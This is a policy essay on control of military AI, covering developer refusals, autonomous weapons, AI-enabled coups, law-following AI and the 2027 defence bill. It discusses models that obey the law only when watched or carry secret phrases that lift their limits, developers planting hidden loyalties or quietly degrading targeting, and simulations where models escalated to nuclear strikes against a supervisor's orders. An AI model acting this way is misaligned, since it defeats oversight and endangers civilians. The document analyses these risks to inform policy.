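An officer running a rescue might send a model 200 requests in one night to translate radio calls, plot routes and track fuel. If the model wrongly refuses one request in a thousand, the chance of at least one refusal that night is about 18%. Most refusals would delay the work by a few seconds, but one that came while helicopters were in the air could lead to deaths. That would be true even if the developer meant well, and Thayer argues that a supplier's power to withhold or alter its technology is a risk even if the supplier never intends sabotage.

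Much of this danger comes from refusals that planners don't expect. If a model always declines the same documented kinds of request, planners can give that work to a person or another model before the operation starts.

Wei and Shu want militaries to build their software so that they can replace any model. They define "decision sovereignty" as the state's control over six things: which outputs may inform which actions, which model gets which task, which version runs, what a model refuses, what records the system keeps, and who gives final approval. In their design, software that the state owns sits between the models and the officer:

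1. The state's software records where each piece of data came from and sends the task to one or more models.
2. The models return their answers in a common format.
3. The software checks the answers against the military's own rules and sends doubtful cases to senior staff.
4. An officer approves or rejects the result, and the software logs each step.

If one model refuses, the software can try another, or staff can do the work more slowly by hand. Wei and Shu propose testing every purchase by asking whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

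Their paper contains no experiments and promotes their own framework, whose inner workings they keep secret. Replacing a model is also harder than the design implies, since Palantir had to rewrite parts of Maven to remove Claude. But the basic idea is sound, and it weakens the case for punishing a developer that refuses, because a military that can switch models doesn't need to force a developer to supply one.

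Software that passes a refused request to another model also removes any protection the refusal gave, because it would pass on unlawful requests as well as lawful ones. Wei and Shu rely on the state's own rules and reviewers to stop unlawful requests, and they would not let a model's output trigger an attack directly. These safeguards may be enough if the reviewers are honest and free to object.

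### Two objections to autonomous weapons

Developers often know better than their customers where a model is unreliable, because they have watched it fail in tests. That is a good reason for them to issue warnings, but a weaker reason to give them a veto. An aircraft maker publishes a maximum safe speed, but a pilot trying to escape a missile may decide to exceed it, and few people would want the maker to be able to cut the engines. Anthropic also couldn't see how Claude performed on classified networks, so military testers may have known about some failures before its engineers did.

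Amodei told the Pentagon that he objected to using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare because it could not yet do it reliably. That objection could stop applying as models improve. Suppose trained crews mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one 2% of the time, and a model does so 6% of the time. At those rates, the model shouldn't attack alone. But if its error rate fell to 1% in realistic conditions, including jamming and disguised vehicles, the same concern for civilians would favour the model over the crew.

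Christof Heyns, then the United Nations investigator on unlawful killings, made the moral argument in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over people, partly because they are not mortal themselves. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be blamed for a war crime that an autonomous weapon committed. One reply to Sparrow is that the commander who launches the weapon can take responsibility, as with a missile. Heyns's argument is harder to answer with evidence, because it would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake.

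These objections call for different contract terms. If a limit is based on reliability, the contract should specify which test would end it and who will run the test. If the developer alone judges the result, it can keep a moral ban in place by repeatedly calling the model unready, while the Pentagon, if it alone judges, can call the model ready whenever it wants the weapon. A moral limit needs no test, but engineers have no special authority to set that limit, because knowing how a model fails doesn't qualify them to decide who may kill.

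Better models can make the problem of surveillance worse. US police have wrongly arrested at least 12 people after face recognition software misidentified them, according to the ACLU and CDT. A more accurate system would make fewer such mistakes, but it would also be better at finding everyone who attended a protest. Better models could resolve Amodei's worry that Claude might collect more information than its user intended, but they would strengthen the objection to mass surveillance itself.

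### Soldiers who refuse

In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out and that he had not carried out the order, though Yoon disputed this account. The lawmakers met and voted to end martial law within hours. If machines had surrounded the building, the result might have depended on which orders their software was designed to reject.

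American soldiers have a legal duty to disobey some unlawful orders, even from the president. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) describes this duty as one of several ways the law restrains a government through the people who work for it. Someone who wants to become a dictator needs the army, the police and the civil service, and people in any of them may refuse. If a plot needs 20 commanders, and each has an independent 20% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them obey is about 1%. If machines that always obey replace 18 of them, the chance rises to 64%. Real commanders watch one another, so their choices aren't independent, but replacing them with machines still leaves the would-be dictator fewer people to persuade.

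Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson discusses in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). They warn that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, which would let a very small group seize power even in an established democracy. Armies are still far from this point, since even a single strike drone needs a team of people. But armies want fewer people to control more machines, for reasons unrelated to coups, and the danger increases as this happens.

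Soldiers' refusals have never been a dependable safeguard. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him, sent the troops anyway and later imprisoned him. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese civilians, and only a few refused to take part. Armies also overthrow elected governments. Machines that obeyed the government would not do this, but they would leave citizens with less protection from the government. Whether it matters more to protect the government from its generals or citizens from the government depends on the country.

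### Training machines to follow the law

O'Keefe et al. use the term "AI henchman" for an AI agent that will break the law whenever this helps its boss. In one of their stories, a team of AI agents carries out a president's order to kill a political rival by hacking the rival's self-driving campaign bus and steering it off a bridge, killing everyone on board. Fear of prison might lead human officers to refuse such an order, but it would not deter a machine. O'Keefe et al. therefore want developers to train AI agents to refuse illegal orders.

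Requiring AI agents to follow the law would answer much of the accountability objection, because the law, rather than a company, would set the limits. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest that Congress attach this requirement to funding, so that an agency would have to prove its AI agents follow the law before using them. They focus on domestic powers such as surveillance, prosecution and prisons, not war abroad. They would start with a core of constitutional and criminal law, since following every regulation would be impractical.

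The main obstacle for law-following AI is probably its dependence on the facts users give it, rather than its legal knowledge. In a 2023 test that O'Keefe et al. cite, GPT-4 applied legal rules correctly 82% of the time but recalled them correctly only 59% of the time, and models have improved greatly since then. In one of the paper's examples, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine. A law-following AI would refuse to forge the note, but one working in the prison pharmacy might accept it as genuine.

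It is also hard to be sure that the training will last. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, argues that AI alignment research undermines the assumption that developers can durably build legal compliance into a model. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan acknowledge the difficulty. A model might obey the law only when it is watched, or have a secret phrase that turns off its limits. Perhaps for these reasons, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe the technology as only "plausibly desirable".

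Someone also has to tell the model what the law means. If the president's lawyers do it, they would have told a model in 2002 that warrantless wiretapping was legal. If the developer does it, a private company is again setting the limits. Courts would be better placed, but they usually rule long after the event and may never see a secret programme. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan list the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch as an open problem for their proposal.

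A model could instead refuse only orders that are obviously illegal, which is close to what military law requires of soldiers. It would refuse to attack the campaign bus, but might well help to collect phone records under a clever reading of "relevant". It would also help with any surveillance or autonomous attack that the law allows, including the kinds that Anthropic ruled out. Training a model to follow the law can therefore replace part of the check that soldiers provide, but not limits stricter than the law.

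### A developer with hidden control

A developer that can train a model to refuse to carry out a massacre could also train it to obey the developer in secret. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar imagine a case in which the head of an AI company builds military robots that pass every security test and later carry out a coup. A developer with this power would be more dangerous than a general, because copies of one model could be running in every unit.

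Fortune (2026) reported that Lin found no "articulable basis" for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. But an army shouldn't have to rely on a company's character, which can change under a new owner or chief executive. Google's pledge not to work on weapons lasted less than seven years. Governments also change, but they do so in public and, in a democracy, by a vote.

*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends auditing models for secret loyalties and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If four developers each supply a quarter of an army's machines, a disloyal one controls only that quarter. The auditors would need access to the model's weights and training records, which developers guard closely. But a developer that wants the public to trust its stated limits has a reason to let an independent auditor check for undisclosed ones.

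### Three cases

The positions are easier to compare when applied to the same three cases. In the first case, an army plans a lawful strike on an ammunition depot near a town, and the developer's staff think it is wrong. In the second, an official illegally orders a list of everyone who has phoned the opposition's headquarters. In the third, two foreign countries are at war. One uses the developer's model, and the developer's owner supports the other.

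| Who holds control | Lawful strike | Unlawful surveillance | Owner who takes sides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government alone | Goes ahead | Goes ahead unless officials or courts stop it | No effect |
| Developer, through an open limit | Goes ahead, by other means if the limit covers it | Breaks the contract, but may escape notice | Owner can decline the next contract |
| Model trained to follow the law | Goes ahead | Model refuses if it can tell the order is illegal | No effect if the training is honest |
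| Developer, through a secret or sudden power to stop | May fail halfway | Stops if the developer finds out | Owner can help one side win |

Sole government control works well in the first and third cases but leaves the second to the government's own staff and the courts. A secret or sudden power to stop could be useful in the second case but is dangerous in the other two. The owner in the third case might not even need to switch anything off. It could secretly make the model slightly worse at recognising targets. If 50 attacks then produced 35 hits instead of 40, the army might blame the weather or enemy jamming.

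An open limit avoids most of these dangers because the army knows about it before relying on the model, and can negotiate, buy a second model or turn down the deal. The limit also gives the army's lawyers something to cite when an official asks for a forbidden search. Citizens most need protection when officials are willing to break the law in secret, but an open limit does the least good in those cases.

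Advance notice would make an open limit safer still. A developer could promise to keep its model running for six months after ending a contract, so that no commander would lose it during an operation. In the surveillance case, though, the developer would have to support a crime for those six months. It would have good reason to stop that use at once, but it might be relying on a newspaper report about records it could not see. A judge or inspector with a security clearance could examine the records and order that use to stop within days, without interrupting the military's other work.

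## Laws, testing rules and treaties as substitutes for developer control

Laws could replace much of what developers have tried to achieve through contracts. An inspector with a security clearance, for example, can stop an illegal search only if a law creates the post and specifies what to look for. Elected lawmakers would set the limits, which answers the objection that nobody elected the developer. In June 2026 a US Senate committee approved detailed rules for autonomous weapons, but six months later it was unclear how many of them would become law.

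### Why a rule for everyone is different

Suppose two equally good developers compete for a $100 million contract, and the Pentagon prefers the one with fewer limits. If neither bans mass surveillance, each has an even chance of winning and can expect $50 million on average. If only one bans it, that one loses the contract. If a law imposes the ban on both, their chances are even again. The ban then costs each developer only what it spends on complying, say $2 million, rather than the $50 million it would cost a developer acting alone. A developer that can't afford to keep a limit by itself may therefore be glad to see Congress impose it.

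A law can also bind the buyer. The Pentagon would then have to follow the rule even if it switched suppliers. The rule would also apply when it used an open-weight model or one from its own laboratories, where no supplier can refuse.

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directives, and the Barrier Removal Board that Hegseth set up in January can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Only Congress can repeal a statute, but the government's lawyers would still be the first to interpret it, and they might do so in secret.

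### What the Senate committee approved in June

Congress sets defence policy through the annual National Defense Authorization Act, and members attach many other proposals to it because it nearly always passes. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version for 2027 included a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI. According to the Arms Control Association, most of the framework came from a bill that Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons introduced on June 8. The committee's Republican majority accepted the framework.

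The framework keeps the Pentagon's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It also specifies that operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down, and that a fail-safe must let them take manual control. The system must give them adequate data while it runs, and keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would have to test systems in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts, and collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one repository. The framework would bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

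These rules cover much the same ground as the four powers that make up developer control, but they give the powers to other people.

| Developer's power | Nearest substitute in the Senate text | Who would hold it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| See how the military uses the system | Target records and the incident repository | The Pentagon |
| Limit a use | Human responsibility, compliance with the law, the nuclear ban | Congress sets the limit and the Pentagon applies it |
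| Change the system | Testing standards that a faulty system would fail | The Pentagon's testers |
| Stop it | Controls to intervene or shut down | Operators and commanders |

The Pentagon would hold most of these powers. That makes sense for preventing accidents, since commanders don't want weapons that attack the wrong people. It protects less well against misuse that senior officials order, because those officials would also control the records.

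The mistaken strike on the Iranian girls' school shows how much the records might help. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes technology scholar Kevin Baker's argument that the Maven targeting system and the officials behind it were much more to blame than Claude. The site had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016, but nobody had updated the database. A record of the target data would have helped investigators trace the mistake to that entry, but only after the strike had killed the children. An incident repository might have done more if earlier near misses caused by old records had prompted someone to check the rest of the database.

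The rule on intervention would be harder to apply to a drone without an antenna, like the Russian one that struck Zaporizhzhia. Nobody can call such a drone back because it receives no signals, which is also why it can't be jammed. An army that wanted these drones might argue that a timer, or a limit on the area the drone may search, counts as a fail-safe. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to accept that argument or give up some protection against jamming.

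### What the text leaves out

The Arms Control Association says the Senate text is less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic proposals. Rules about weapons do not stop an intelligence unit from searching for the people at a protest.

The nuclear ban covers the decision to launch but not the choice of targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning AI from nuclear targeting as well. Without that ban, a model could recommend which cities or missile silos to hit, and a president with ten minutes to decide might simply approve the list.

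Some evidence suggests that such advice could be dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024), who had five language models play military or foreign policy leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in twelve newer models, including nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders. Developers have since replaced most of these models, and a simulation may not predict how a model would advise real officials. But the results are a reason to worry about a model's recommendations even when a person makes the final decision.

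The text also doesn't deal directly with the deputy secretary's power to waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon. In *The NDAA*, a commentary on the defence bills, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) find it unclear whether this power would survive the Senate's new standards. The 2026 defence law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days, with its reasons and expected duration. The Pentagon doesn't have to report extensions, so a waiver that officials expected to last six months could continue for years without a new notice.

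Another Democratic proposal, Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would set design and safety requirements for autonomous weapons and for semi-autonomous ones, which do not currently require the senior review. The requirements could affect a weapon that fires at any target an officer clicks on.

The Senate committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies and supported its plans for generative AI and AI agents, so its rules were not meant to slow the department down. Lawmakers can consistently want both more autonomous weapons and better ones, but every new system adds to the testers' work. Another section, from the Democrat Mark Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton, would have the Pentagon study whether using AI erodes soldiers' skills. The fail-safe rule depends on those skills, because operators who have forgotten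 how to do the job by hand can make little use of manual control.

### The compromise bill of December 2026

On July 14, the full Senate voted 50 to 46 on whether to start considering the committee's bill, short of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House passed its own version on July 22.

The version the House committee had approved in June gave the Pentagon more freedom. Basumallik and colleagues explain that it required the department to update its autonomous weapons policy within a year and to preserve commanders' existing responsibility for the use of force. The new policy would need procedures for identifying who authorises, supervises and ends an attack, but the Pentagon would write most of the details itself.

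On December 8 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the defense bill, based on its own bill and the one the House had passed. The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) calls it the final text, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two chambers released versions that still differed.

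It is not yet clear how much of the Senate committee's framework survived. The contents list of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes sections on the Pentagon's operational test office, regional test centres, an alternative testing route for some programmes, and autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships. So the negotiators did deal with testing, but a title such as "improving the requirement" could mean a stricter rule or a looser one.

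Senator Kelly added language to the Senate bill that would write the Pentagon's 2023 directive into law. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer say the provision would effectively override President Trump's June order to update the directive, because the Pentagon could not use the update to remove people from decisions to kill. If the negotiators kept only the House committee's approach, the Pentagon could still loosen its own standard.

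The negotiators left out limits on the war with Iran, which suggests they were reluctant to restrict the Pentagon during a conflict. The rules on autonomous weapons had a better chance because Republicans on the Senate committee had accepted them.

### Who would enforce the rules

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it didn't want the armed services to be the only judges of their own weapons. The office checks whether a weapon works when ordinary troops use it under realistic conditions, and reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary. The Senate framework would make it responsible for testing autonomous systems too.

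The office is losing the means to do this. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. In May 2025, Hegseth had already ordered it to cut its staff by about half. With fewer people, the office could follow fewer programmes closely, just as the number of autonomous systems is growing. Congress could restore the money, and some testing could move to the armed services, but their testers work for the organisations that want the weapons.

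The Senate bill might also create a tester with a conflict of interest. It includes a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. The Arms Control Association says the bill would require the Pentagon to set up the command, while Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* says the bill would only allow it. According to PolicyRisk, which publishes unofficial summaries of bills, the command's leader would be the main authority for operational tests of these systems. If so, the commander responsible for getting drones to the troops would also decide whether the drones were ready.

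A separate team handles general-purpose models. The 2026 defence law required the Pentagon to form this team, led by its chief AI officer, to write a standard method for assessing the models the department uses. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the method is due by June 2027 and assessments of major systems by January 2028, two years after the law passed. A developer that releases a new model every three months will have released about eight in those two years. The law counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. A targeting tool with 40 expert users might be far more dangerous than a popular program for writing emails, but it would not have to be assessed as a major system.

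The same law created a committee of senior officials to prepare for more advanced AI. The committee must report to Congress by January 31, 2027, but has no staff or budget of its own. As of June 30, 2026, there was no public sign that it had met.

Congress can enforce its deadlines by withholding money. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes that the Senate version restricts officials' travel until they meet set objectives. This penalty affects officials personally, and Congress can impose it without cancelling a weapon that troops need. It works only if the reports lawmakers receive show when officials have missed an objective.

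### Using contracts to reward safety

The Pentagon can also influence what developers do through what it pays for. Tying part of a contract's payment to test results, for example, would offset some of the reward for speed in Hegseth's January memorandum.

Holding back part of a payment until a model passes a test gives the developer a financial reason to prepare only if the amount is large enough. Suppose a contract pays $100 million, but the Pentagon holds back $20 million until the model passes. By spending another $5 million on preparation, the developer can raise its chance of passing from 60% to 90%. The extra 30 percentage points are worth $6 million on average, which is more than the preparation costs. If the Pentagon held back only $10 million, the same improvement would be worth $3 million, and the developer would be better off financially without the extra preparation.

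Such payments have often disappointed. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that incentive fees had largely failed to make contractors deliver the F-35 and its engines on time. The compromise defence bill has a section on following the auditors' recommendations about those fees. An incentive fee doesn't work if officials pay it even when the contractor falls short, which they may be tempted to do when they need the product and have no other supplier. The Pentagon has several developers on its networks, so it is in a better position to withhold payment from one of them.

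Who runs the test matters as much as the size of the fee. A developer that tests its own system will probably pass it, and a Pentagon office with a deadline to meet may not be much stricter. An outside laboratory is more independent if it doesn't rely on the developer for future business. The laboratory should also keep its questions secret and change them often, or developers will prepare for them and neglect everything else.

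Audit rights can apply in either direction, and the government may want to inspect a developer's training records for hidden loyalties or weak security. The 2026 defence law moves towards this by directing the Pentagon to apply new security practices to AI contractors, through its purchasing rules or a similar mechanism. But Basumallik and colleagues point out that officials must weigh the benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down, and Hegseth has already said he considers delay the greater risk.

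An audit of the military's use of AI would do more to replace developer control. An inspector with a security clearance could draw a random sample of prompts and check them against the law and the contract. If one prompt in 1,000 was part of an illegal search, a sample of 3,000 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. The inspector might not recognise it, since each step of a surveillance task can look innocent. But the inspector can ask the analyst what the search was for and follow the results through other records.

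Failure reports are most useful when many units share them. If a fault appears once in 10,000 uses and each unit uses the model 500 times a month, one unit will see it about once in 20 months and probably think nothing of it. A hundred units that pool their reports will see it five times a month. But people hide mistakes that could lose them money or a promotion. American aviation has dealt with this since the 1970s through a confidential reporting system, run by NASA, that gives pilots some protection from penalties if they report their own errors. A military version would need similar protection for soldiers and suppliers, with exceptions for deliberate crimes.

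Most testing rules concern whether a system works. A model could pass every test and earn its developer every fee while helping officials do something illegal, so tests and fees can't replace audits of how the model is used.

Some purchasing rules would weaken developers further. Field reports that both chambers' bills would, by default, give the government broad rights to use its suppliers' technical data, partly so that the military can repair its own equipment. It is unclear whether these rights could ever cover a model's weights. If they did, the Pentagon could remove the model's refusals.

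### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

An American law does not restrain Russia or China, so some governments want a treaty. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In 2019 they adopted eleven nonbinding guiding principles, including one that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons.

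Much of the later discussion has followed a two-part approach, in which states would ban autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, such as those that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, and regulate the rest by limiting their targets, duration or area of use. A group of government experts was due to report on possible elements of an agreement to the convention's review conference in November 2026. It is unclear what the conference decided.

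The convention works by consensus, so one state can block a binding agreement. In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the UN General Assembly to continue work on the subject, and Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The General Assembly can start negotiations by majority vote, but it can't force a state to join the resulting treaty.

When members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree on a full ban on anti-personnel landmines, a group of states negotiated one separately and signed it in 1997. They have since destroyed tens of millions of mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave, citing the threat from Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise change the behavior of many armies but lose the members most afraid of a rival outside it.

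Even a strong treaty of this kind would cover only some of the uses developers have tried to limit. The convention deals with weapons used in armed conflict, so a government could comply fully and still use a model to watch its own citizens.

### Promises between rivals

Fujimoto and Benz doubt that the time is right for a treaty limiting military AI, because countries are still working out what they want from the technology. The nuclear history they describe also suggests that governments have little reason to accept limits while they believe they are winning in AI. While the United States had a large lead over the Soviet Union, it concentrated on keeping it, and the main treaties came after the gap had closed.

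In the meantime, they suggest confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting what either side may own. In 1972, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to stop their warships and aircraft from harassing each other at sea, but neither had to give up any ships.

Two navies with autonomous patrol boats could similarly agree to keep the boats at least two kilometres from crewed ships. Each could check the other's compliance by radar, without seeing its software. The navies could also announce large tests in advance and set up a hotline for reporting malfunctions. If a boat then strayed across a border, the other side would have some reason to believe it was an accident.

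In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and two years later Trump and Xi reportedly extended the idea to military decisions in general. Such statements are hard to check, but a domestic law can make them more believable. If Congress enacted the Senate's nuclear ban, Chinese officials could read it, and a president would have to change or violate the law to break the promise. Xi faces no equivalent check, so a Chinese law would reassure Americans much less.

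### How to check software

Inspectors can't tell from the outside what a drone's software will do. Fujimoto and Benz add that private companies lead AI development and that the technology changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. Researchers are trying to predict what a model will do by studying its internal workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

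Random inspection could solve part of the problem. Suppose a state has secretly put banned software on 10% of its 5,000 drones. Inspectors who examine 30 drones at random have about a 96% chance of finding at least one that has it. They would need to arrive unannounced, because a technician with a few hours' warning could reinstall the permitted version. They would also need to confirm that the state had declared all its drones, and few armies would give a rival the access to do that.

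A digital fingerprint would require less trust. A standard formula turns a file of any size into a short code, and changing a single character of the file produces a different code. A state could give its rival the code for its approved drone software while keeping the software secret. Inspectors could later compute the code from a drone they selected, or from wreckage if the memory survived, and compare the two. A match would prove that the drone carried the declared version, but not that this version requires human approval before it attacks. The two sides would have to test that together or find a laboratory they both trusted. They would also need a new code after every update, and armies at war change their drones constantly.

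Any of these methods could fail against a government determined to cheat, especially one that could switch its whole fleet to autonomous attack on the first day of a war. They would be more useful to governments that want to show restraint but need some evidence that their rival is doing the same. Even the best-verified treaties can lapse, as New START did in February 2026, ending the limits on American and Russian nuclear warheads. Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to lead the search for better methods, since diplomats can't invent them alone. Developers could help even if they had no say over how an army uses their models.
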